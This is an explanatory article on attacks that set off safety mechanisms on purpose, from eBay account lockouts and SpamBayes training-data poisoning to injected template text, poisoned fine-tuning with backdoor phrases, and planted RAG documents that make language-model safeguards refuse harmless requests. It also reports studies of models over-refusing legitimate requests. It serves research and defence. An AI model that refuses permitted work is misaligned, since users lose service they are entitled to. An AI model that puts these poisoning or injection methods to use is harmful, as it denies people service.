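# Attacks that trigger AI safety modes to deny service or force a downgrade

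## What a safety mode is and what an attacker gains from setting it off

A safety mode is a restricted state that a system enters when it detects possible danger. For example, a bank freezes a card after a run of odd purchases, an email filter moves a suspicious message out of the inbox, and an AI chatbot declines a question that looks like a request for help with a weapon. These responses limit the damage when the danger is real, but a false alarm blocks a legitimate purchase, message or question.

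An attacker can exploit that downside by setting off the protection on purpose, rather than trying to get past it as most attackers do. The aim is to make other people lose a service or end up on a weaker version of it. This idea is much older than AI chatbots, and the simplest example needs only a login page.

### The four parts of a safety mode

A safety mode has four parts: a detector that looks for signs of danger, a rule that turns the detector's output into an action, a restricted state, and a rule for returning to normal. The restricted state may be a full stop or a fallback, which is an alternative path, protocol version or model that takes over when the preferred one is blocked or unavailable. The trigger is the input or event that makes the system enter the restricted state.

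Account lockout has all four. The detector counts failed logins, and the rule sets how many are too many. In the restricted state, the account rejects every login, even one with the right password, until a timer runs out or an administrator unlocks it. The purpose is to stop people from guessing passwords.

*CWE-645*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers account lockouts that are too easy to trigger. Its example is a well-known attack on the auction site eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user name. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords for that name. eBay then locked the account for a while, and the rival placed a bid that the locked-out bidder could not answer.

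The counter and the lock both worked correctly. But anyone who knew the user name could produce failed logins at no cost, and the lock applied to the account rather than to whoever was guessing. The return rule also mattered, because this lock outlasted the auction, while one of a few seconds would have been useless to the rival.

A chatbot that refuses requests is another example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs safety classifiers alongside several of them. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed, so it is the detector here. When it flags a request, the rule may be to decline. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, the refusal comes back as an ordinary reply rather than an error, with a marker showing that it is a refusal and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic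 warns in the guide that harmless security, biology and machine-learning work can also set off the classifiers.

Waiting may not return a chatbot to normal, because it processes the earlier conversation again at each turn, and the text that caused the first refusal may well cause the next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, advises people to edit the earlier message before they retry. This is reasonable advice for someone who knows which message caused the problem, but less useful if the trigger came from elsewhere.

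Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. The same network then detects the danger, decides what to do and writes the refusal, so these steps aren't split among separate components. The word "safeguard" covers both this trained behavior and a separate classifier.

### False alarms, misses and no verdict at all

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless input as dangerous, and a false negative when it lets a dangerous input through. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties each error to a security goal. False negatives violate integrity, which here means keeping attackers away from whatever the system protects. False positives violate availability, which means keeping attackers from interfering with normal operation, because the detector itself turns away legitimate activity. In the paper's examples, a virus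 author wants the virus to pass the filter, while an unscrupulous merchant wants the filter to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them. A false positive that someone causes deliberately, as the merchant does, is an adversarial false positive.

More recent definitions are a bit wider. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an availability attack as deliberate interference with other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system. It defines an integrity attack as one that forces a system to perform badly at its intended job and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Under these definitions, a planted false alarm could count as both, since the detector gives the answer the attacker wanted and a user loses access as a result.

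The same taxonomy lists prompt injection under both headings. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, email or file, to affect the system's behaviour. The person using the AI may never see this text, but the detector often reads the same material, so planted text can cause a false positive. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files, so content the user did not type can trigger a block.

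Developers partly choose how easily a detector gives false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such choice. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It deliberately set the boundary so that the classifier also blocked a "safety margin" of very probably harmless requests. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's account covers only accidental false positives, but a wide margin presumably helps an attacker too, because harmless text needs less alteration to trigger the classifier.

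Sometimes the detector crashes or runs out of time before it gives a verdict. A system that then lets the request through is said to fail open, and one that blocks it is said to fail closed. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends failing closed for AI agents that can take sensitive security actions, meaning that the agent should not take a proposed action if nobody can review it. An attacker can exploit either choice, and which one does more harm depends on the setting.

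MITRE's *CWE-636* uses "failing open" more broadly, for any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. One of its examples is a network switch, a device that normally sends each message only towards the machine it is meant for. If an attacker floods the switch with false addresses, its address table can overflow, and some switches then broadcast every message to the whole network, where an eavesdropper can listen. The attacker triggers this fallback by causing a real failure, not by making a detector raise a false alarm.

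### Why testers mostly look for misses

Most security research on AI safeguards concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce something harmful despite its safeguards. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) argue that researchers have neglected the opposite error, in which a safeguard rejects a safe request. In the attack they study, a user sends an ordinary request to a server that runs a model and its safeguard, and an attacker tries to make the server reject it. A jailbreaker looks for a version of an unsafe request that the safeguard will judge safe, whereas this attacker wants the safeguard to judge other people's safe requests unsafe. The attacker can attempt this by altering what reaches the safeguard or by corrupting the safeguard itself.

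The usual tests would not show that this attacker had succeeded, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how AI models refuse to help with legitimate cybersecurity work, points out that common safety benchmarks treat every refusal as a good result.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model only on harmful requests can be misleading. The study sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four small open models, first in plain text and then disguised with lookalike characters in place of letters. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were disguised, it refused 99% of both and so no longer told them apart. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests but only 30%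 of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank Llama slightly ahead, at 99% to 91%.

The experiment tested models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and did not involve an attack on a user. The effect also depends on the disguise: with a second kind of lettering, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The experiment does show a gap in testing. Researchers have built benchmarks for over-refusal, which is refusing safe requests, but the two that the team checked use ordinary wording, while tests of disguised text concentrate on harmful requests. Neither kind of test focuses on harmless text that looks suspicious, which is roughly what someone planting a false positive would be trying to produce.

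### Denial and downgrade

An attacker who sets off a safety mode may want to deny service or force a downgrade. Denial of service stops legitimate users from getting a service, as happened to the eBay bidder. A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker option than the parties would otherwise have chosen. The broadcasting switch is closer to a downgrade, because messages still arrived but without the privacy the switch normally gave them.

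The term "downgrade" comes from cryptography. A browser and a website may both support a modern form of encryption and keep an older one for compatibility. An attacker between them interferes with the connection until they settle on the older one. The attack needs no false positive if the software responds to a failed connection by trying weaker encryption. The victims may not notice the attack because the page still loads.

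An attacker who denies service usually wants the interruption itself, because an auction closes or a competitor's shop loses an afternoon's sales while the service is down. An attacker who forces a downgrade more often wants to use it for something else, such as reading traffic that the stronger encryption would have protected. A downgrade doesn't always reduce security, though. When an AI service passes a flagged request to a less capable model, the user may get a worse answer from a model that has strong safeguards of its own.

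The same trigger can cause a downgrade or a denial of service, depending on a user's settings. By default, a blocked request to Fable 5 in the Claude app may go to another model. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

The most obvious victim is the user, who loses time or access and sometimes money. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the three categories where it measures few false positives, so a customer whose request is wrongly refused in one of them pays for an empty reply. The harm can also reach people who rely on the system's output without using it themselves. If an AI tool refuses to examine a suspicious file, the people whose computers later run that file are worse off. Operators lose as well. Barreno and colleagues note that users who notice a detector's errors may lose confidence in it and abandon it,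 which would leave the system with no protection.

Attacks differ greatly in what the attacker must control. The eBay rival needed a user name. Other attacks require a position on the network between two computers, or influence over the examples a filter learns from. Barreno and colleagues separate attacks that alter a detector's training from attacks that exploit errors in a detector that is already trained. They also distinguish attacks on one particular input, such as a message that somebody wants blocked, from attacks that make a detector fail on inputs in general.

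### What an AI provider can do when a classifier fires

Refusal is one of several ways a provider can respond. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Safety checks* together describe responses ranging from a change the user might never notice to cutting off a whole company's access.

| Response | What happens | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the answer | The provider adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model, and the user still gets a reply | Anthropic |
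| Delaying the answer | The reply waits for a further check; if the check fails, no text appears | OpenAI |
| Blocking the request | The user gets a refusal or an error, sometimes partway through an answer | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Switching models | A less capable model answers, and a notice tells the user so | Anthropic |
| Acting on one user or account | The provider warns the account holder, suspends access or ends it | Anthropic, OpenAI |
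| Acting on an organisation | Everyone who reaches the model through that organisation loses access | OpenAI, OpenAI |

The harm from a false positive depends heavily on which of these responses follows and how it ends. A delay ends by itself, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. A suspension over suspicious cybersecurity activity can last seven days, though a customer can ask support to end it sooner. In the strictest case, OpenAI blocks an individual end user after what it considers a high-confidence violation. OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock such a user's identifier, so this safety mode has no rule for returning to normal service.

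Providers generally act against an account only after more than one flag. OpenAI warns an organisation before cutting off its access for repeated high-risk requests, and its cybersecurity rules call for human review and warnings before it suspends a single end user. A single false positive should therefore block an answer without leading to the loss of an account. After repeated flags, OpenAI can suspend one person if the business that built the application labels its traffic by user. Otherwise, it may suspend the entire organisation, which would also cut off customers whose own requests were harmless.

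## Poisoned training data that makes filters block good messages

Many email filters learn to recognize spam from messages that people have already received. Anyone can send a message, so an attacker can supply some of the training examples. Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data to change what a model learns. It can make a spam filter block a legitimate message (a false positive) that no one had written at the time of the attack.

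### How a learning filter scores a message

SpamBayes, a free filter that first appeared in 2002, is the best-known test case. It learns from messages labelled as spam or as "ham", which means legitimate mail, and it sorts new messages into ham, spam and unsure. For each word w, it first calculates a raw score:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_H and N_S are the numbers of good and spam messages in the training set, and N_H(w) and N_S(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N_H·N_S shows that the score is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of good messages that contain it. A word scores 0 if it appears only in good messages and 1 if it appears only in spam. Robinson (2003), who set out the method in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, used shares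 so that the score would not depend on how much spam a person receives.

Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages. One word appeared in 2 good messages and no spam, so it scores 0. A more common word appeared in 100 good messages and 5 spam messages, so it scores about 0.05. An attacker then sends 20 messages that contain both words, and the filter learns them as spam, which raises the spam count, N_S, to 1,020. The rare word now scores 1,000×20 / (1,000×20 + 1,020×2), or about 0.91. The common word scores 1,000×25 / (1,000×25 + 1,020×100), or about 0.20.

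The rare word's score changes so much because the word had appeared in only two good messages. Names of people, companies and projects are often this rare, and they are also the words that distinguish a particular message from the rest of someone's mail.

SpamBayes doesn't use the raw score directly. A word that has appeared in a single message, which was spam, would score 1, although one message is hardly proof. The filter therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess x, to which it gives the weight of s messages:

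f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word. Peters (2002), in a change to the program's settings file titled *spambayes Options.py*, put x at 0.5 and s at 0.45, and called the option of no smoothing "a disaster". With these settings, the word from a single spam message scores 0.84 instead of 1. Smoothing changes the two example words much less:

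| Word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 good messages, 0 spam | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| In 100 good messages, 5 spam | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Smoothing protects against jumping to conclusions from too little evidence. It offers little protection here because the attacker has supplied 20 messages' worth.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks up to 150 of its words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. With n words, and with F as the cumulative chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, the calculation is:

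H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H falls towards 0 when the message contains many words typical of good mail, and S falls towards 0 when it contains many words typical of spam. By default, the filter labels a message good if I is 0.15 or less, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure in between. If the message contains strong evidence of both kinds, H and S are both near 0 and I is near 0.5. Robinson's example is a message in which a friend forwards spam to discuss it.

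As long as a message still has enough strongly "good" words, H stays near 0 and I cannot rise much above 0.5. Poisoning some of its words may therefore get the message marked as unsure, but to get it marked as spam, the attacker must spoil most of the evidence in its favour.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Researchers had tried something similar before anyone attacked SpamBayes this way. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 test by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter's precision fell, meaning that a larger share of the messages it flagged were legitimate.

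*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes the attack in detail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers, and the filter is always trained on the attacker's messages as spam. This training condition is easy to meet because the messages really are spam. An organisation that retrains its filter every week on all incoming mail would include them automatically, and a person labelling them by hand would label them correctly. Correct labels still mistrain the filter, because it treats every word in a spam message as a sign of spam.

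In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows little about the victim's mail and fills messages with a huge number of ordinary words. The attacker wants to block so much good mail that the victim switches the filter off or has to search the spam folder constantly, either of which makes the victim see more spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on real mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added three kinds of attack message. The first was an idealised message containing every possible word, which no real email could hold. The second used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the third used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36%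 of good mail. It did more damage than the dictionary version because it included slang and misspellings found in real emails.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages are enormous, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. Justin Mason (2008), the creator of the SpamAssassin filter and a co-author of the 2004 test, noted their size in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message.

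The focused attack needs far fewer words but more knowledge of the target message. The attacker wants to block a particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and can guess some of its words. The attacker's spam mentions the rival's name, products and staff, so the filter comes to associate those words with spam. Words that the attacker leaves out become slightly less suspicious because they now appear in a smaller share of all spam, but this effect is too small to offset the first.

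In the main experiment, the team chose 20 good emails at random as targets and added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox. (The paper gives this as 16% of the inbox, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With better guesses, the attack removed the target from the inbox up to 90% of the time.

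The later paper by Barreno and colleagues, which shares several authors with the earlier one, shows how much of this effect consists of "unsure" verdicts. In its tests, attack messages made up 1% of inboxes of about 1,000 messages. When the attacker guessed half of the target's words, the filter marked 23% of targets as spam and 71% as unsure. When the attacker knew every word, it marked 86% as spam and the other 14% as unsure. An unsure verdict does less harm if the mail program leaves such messages in the inbox or moves them to a folder the user checks.

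The rates also vary with the setup. In the 2008 experiment, when 100 attack messages were in a 5,000-message inbox, the filter misclassified the target message only 32% of the time, even though the attacker had guessed half of its words.

### Two defences and what they cost

One defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains small filters with and without the message and compares their results on a set of messages whose correct labels are known. If the message makes the results substantially worse, RONI excludes it from the real filter's training data.

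In a small first trial, Nelson and colleagues caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test, in which RONI rejected a message if its effect on accuracy was more than three standard deviations worse than the typical effect of an ordinary message. The table gives the share of good messages that the filter still classified as good when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. For the focused attacks, it counts only the targeted messages.

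| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 5% | 95% |
| Focused, half of the words guessed | 6% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI stopped every dictionary attack message because such a message makes the filter misclassify mail of all kinds, including the mail RONI tests on. A focused attack message targets one future email, which may look nothing like the test mail. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages.

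The loss in accuracy was modest. RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, yet the filter's detection of spam rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Computing time was a bigger problem, since training took about a hundred times as long, though the team had not tried to speed up its implementation. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI may reject a user's correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they look too different from earlier spam. The filter would then adapt more slowly, though the team did not measure this.

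The other defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and good mail, so higher thresholds might still separate the two. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to set both thresholds instead of using 0.15 and 0.9. They set the lower threshold where missed spam made up 5% or 10% of the messages on the wrong side of it, and the upper one where missed spam made up 95% or 90%.

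With these thresholds, the filter never classified good mail as spam at any attack strength, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. The user would then have to sort the spam by hand, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes modeling spam as a mixture of two kinds, so that poisoned messages can form their own group without changing the filter's model of real spam. Against attack messages made of words from legitimate mail, this defense kept accuracy at around 90% at every attack strength tested, while the accuracy of an ordinary filter of the same type dropped rapidly.

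### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished filter

In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, both SpamBayes attacks are "causative", meaning that they happen at training time, and both violate availability. The dictionary attack is classed as indiscriminate and the focused attack as targeted. An attacker with the same access to training data could instead violate integrity by sending harmless-looking messages with the vocabulary of a planned spam campaign, which may teach the filter to let the campaign through.

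The paper cites a theoretical result that suggests why small amounts of poison can matter. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved that if a learner must keep its error rate below ε, an attacker who fully controls a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent this. For a 1% error rate, that fraction is just under 1%. However, full control includes choosing the labels, which the SpamBayes attacker could not do.

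Barreno and colleagues found few test-time attacks on the availability of learning systems. They suspected that an attacker with no influence over training would find easier ways to deny service. They raised the possibility of sending intrusions that appear to come from an innocent computer, so that an intrusion prevention system blocks it. Prompt injection weakens their argument, because it needs no access to the training data. Poisoned fine-tuning data can also make language models refuse harmless requests.

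Another training-time example comes from network security, where the learner writes blocking rules without human labels. Kim and Karp (2004) built *Autograph* to detect worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. It looks for computers that behave as if infected and analyzes the traffic they send to produce signatures, byte patterns that a network can then block.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) shows how to turn such a system against the network it protects. The attacker first scans the network from a computer they control. Scanning is typical worm behaviour, so Autograph marks that computer as infected. The computer then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests for a resource such as a website. Autograph generates a signature from this traffic and blocks real users who send similar requests. As with SpamBayes,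 the system correctly classifies the source as hostile but wrongly treats everything from that source as a sign of an attack.

In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song proposed a related attack on Polygraph, another signature generator, that adds features of normal traffic to malicious samples. According to Nelson and colleagues, Newsome's team did not evaluate the attack against a real system.

### What is known about deployed filters

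There is little public evidence that anyone has used a dictionary or focused attack against a working email service. In his 2008 post, Mason said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the Dalhousie University report on the 2004 test. This may be because spammers usually want their messages delivered, and training a filter to block good mail is an indirect way to achieve that.

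The best account from a large provider also describes attacks meant to get spam through, not to block good messages. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam".

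Bursztein saw attackers use feedback systems against legitimate content elsewhere. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in the Google and Apple app stores, and a post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He advises designers to assume that people will abuse any feedback mechanism this way, to check whether feedback is authentic, and to combine it with other signals before penalising anyone.

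Large services should also be harder to poison than SpamBayes. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so corrupting one component's word scores would not by itself determine whether a message is blocked. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to training, and comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic. He also suggests a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label correctly before launch. This should catch a dictionary attack, which affects legitimate mail in general. It would probably miss a focused attack, as RONI does, because the targeted message need not resemble anything in the set.

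Laboratory results since 2008 suggest that cleaning the training data does not solve the problem. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past defences that discard unusual training examples. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate on the Enron spam data from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks failed against the same defences. The error rate counts both missed spam and blocked good mail, so it does not show how many legitimate messages a user would lose.

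The effect of poisoning also depends on the dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that a classifier for telling handwritten 1s from 7s resisted existing attacks at 3% poisoning, and even at 10% with data cleaning.

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) called availability attacks like those on SpamBayes "quite rare" in cybersecurity. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) described focused attacks as a persistent challenge, because the attacker knows something about the upcoming message that the filter does not.

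## Inputs that make language model safeguards refuse harmless requests

Safety training can lead a language model to associate harmless wording with refusal, even when nobody has tampered with the training data. The dictionary attack similarly leads a spam filter to associate ordinary words with spam. An attacker who finds such associations in a language model can use them to get other people's requests refused.

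### Why harmless wording can lead to a refusal

In a common form of safety training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Most of these requests also have harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials includes asking for help and making a video, which are both harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model learns to associate these parts with refusal too, and so refuses harmless requests that have similar parts.

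To test this, the team took harmful requests from a training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful content while keeping everything else. GPT-4o then reworded these cleaned-up requests in three versions, each less similar to the original than the last. The model under test was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which someone had modified to refuse very little. The team gave it safety training that minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

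L = α·L_harmful + (1 − α)·L_harmless

L_harmful is large when the model fails to refuse the harmful requests in its training data, and L_harmless is large when it fails to answer the harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused the cleaned-up requests before and after training with α = 0.2.

| Harmless request | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with only the harmful content removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
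| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rewording the requests alone had almost no effect on how often the model refused, so it seems to have linked refusal to their subject more than to their exact words. It refused less often as the content changed, but still refused 45% of the most distant versions. The model trained with α = 1 refused at least 96% of the requests in every version, but its training data contained only refusals.

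The team also compared a Llama 2 model's internal representations of ordinary questions with those of the cleaned-up requests. The questions the model refused were closer to the cleaned-up requests than the questions it answered were.

Similarity probably explains only part of the effect. When the harmless training examples came from a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, the Llama 3 model then refused 96% of school maths problems. These problems have little in common with requests for help with crimes, so some of the effect looks like a general tendency to refuse.

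As a remedy, the team replaced the general collection with 248 harmless examples made from the cleaned-up requests. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, but the share of harmful requests that got through on one benchmark rose from 1% to 8%. The model also still refused 59% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, compared with 17% before any safety training. The team tested only small models and counted refusals by searching for typical apology phrases, which can misjudge a partial answer.

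Larger commercial systems make similar mistakes. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit material. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often cause these refusals, and that the resulting tension between safety and usability also affects jailbreak detectors.

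### The attacker's goal and why average error rates miss it

These refusals are accidents. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack on a server's safeguard the first section introduced, define what it means to cause them deliberately. A user types a prompt, m_u. The user's software adds a template, m_t, which is standing text such as instructions on how to answer, and sends the two joined together, written m_u ⊕ m_t. The safeguard f returns 1 if it judges the request unsafe and 0 if it judges it safe. For a set M of safe prompts, the attacker wants:

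f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0 and f′(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1, for every m_u in M

Here g is the attacker's change to the template, and f′ is the safeguard after any tampering with its training. The attacker may alter the template, the training, or both. An ideal attack makes the safeguard flag all of these requests, which it would otherwise have passed. Real attacks fall short, so the measure of success is the share of safe test prompts that the safeguard flags.

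A low false positive rate on ordinary traffic does not show that a safeguard can resist such an attack. Suppose two safeguards each check the same 10,000 harmless requests and each flags 10 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Someone then adds the same short text to every request, and the first safeguard flags 15 while the second flags 9,700. The original test could not have revealed this difference because none of its requests contained the added text.

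The average false positive rate may not reveal an attack in progress either. Suppose the second safeguard protects a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, of which it normally flags 1,000. An attacker alters the template of one small company that sends 200 requests a day, and the safeguard flags 194 of them. The company has lost 97% of its service, but the overall false positive rate has risen only from 0.10% to about 0.12%.

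Published error rates, such as the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its Constitutional Classifiers++, are usually averages that show how often ordinary users can expect a false alarm. To learn how easily someone could cause false alarms on purpose, testers have to try to cause them.

### Tests on Llama Guard and GPT models

Zhang and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker:

- **White-box prompt injection:** the attacker can add text to the user's template and can read the safeguard's parameters, for example because the safeguard is an open model.
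- **Black-box prompt injection:** the attacker can add text to the template but can only send requests to the safeguard and read its replies.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning:** the attacker supplies examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and leaves the template alone.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor:** the attacker does both, so that the model refuses only when a chosen phrase appears in the request.

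All four need access that most outsiders lack. The team suggests several ways to get it, such as exploiting a software flaw, offering people a ready-made template that contains the planted text, or working for a company that fine-tunes models. Its case study was AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. A public vulnerability database listed 46 flaws in the program, most of them involving improper access to files.

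An attacker who can change files on someone's computer could also stop the program from running, but the team argues that planted text is harder to notice. The user sees only refusals, which seem to come from the AI service.

The safe prompts came from public collections of general questions, programming tasks, maths, logic problems and reading comprehension. The team set some aside for testing and repeated each experiment 20 times. It attacked three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, and three chat models trained to refuse unsafe requests: the open model Vicuna 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table shows the share of safe prompts blocked when the planted text came at the end of the request or at a random position.

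| Safeguard | White-box, at the end | White-box, random position | Black-box, at the end | Black-box, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to set off than the one before. Simple word filters would not have helped much. About 30 characters of planted text, restricted to English words, were enough to block 97.4% of safe prompts on Llama Guard 3. Planted text that also avoided a list of toxic words was about 49 characters long and blocked 97.6%. The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones.

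The rates for GPT-4o were much lower, at 12% to 16%, and the team reports similarly low rates for Gemini. Text prepared for Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2, which comes from the same family, block 66% of requests, but it made GPT-4o block only 0.7%. An attacker therefore could not rely on text developed against an open safeguard to work against a commercial model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that "reasoning models" resist the attack because they work through a request step by step, which makes meaningless text less disruptive. They did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model, and it also differs from Llama Guard in size, training and purpose, since it has to answer the request while Llama Guard only labels it.

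The team tried two existing defences on the open safeguards. One makes random changes to a request before checking it, which may break up the planted text. The other adds text meant to counteract the attacker's. At best, these cut the attack's success rate to around 40%, but they left the safeguards of little use as detectors. Even without an attack, the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

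Inspecting the template is a more practical defence against attacks on templates. The team advises anyone who sees an unusual number of failed requests to check by hand what their software is sending. Deleting the planted text ends the attack, but someone must first suspect that it is there.

### Training a model to refuse

Poisoned fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmless requests and leaves no suspicious text in the user's template. Zhang and colleagues tested it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. After training on ten harmless requests paired with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of safe prompts and GPT-4o refused 2%.

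The backdoor version used 20 examples, some of which showed the model answering normally when the chosen phrase was absent. GPT-3.5 refused 78% of safe prompts when the phrase was present, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. This attack requires changing the template, but the phrase can be an ordinary instruction that would look normal there.

A poisoned model can also refuse questions on particular subjects even when they contain no special phrase. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), an attack on safety training data made several models, including early Llama models, refuse questions about chosen topics such as lawyers or the Democratic Party. The models refused only about 2% of harmless questions on other topics, and their scores for helpfulness and safety did not drop noticeably. A developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to suspect the model. Such a narrow attack may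 be easier to hide than one that makes a model refuse everything.

### Documents that stop a system from answering

An attacker with no access to templates or training may still be able to add a document to a collection that an AI system reads. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds the documents in a database that are most similar to a question and passes them to a language model along with the question. If the database contains web pages, reviews or customer feedback, outsiders can write some of its documents.

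Shafran and colleagues showed that a single planted document could stop a system that answers questions from retrieved documents from answering a particular question, an attack they call jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. A refusal also attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because users can't fact-check a refusal. In this scenario, the attacker knows the exact question, can ask it repeatedly and can edit the planted document between attempts. The attacker doesn't know which model the system uses and can't change anyone else's documents.

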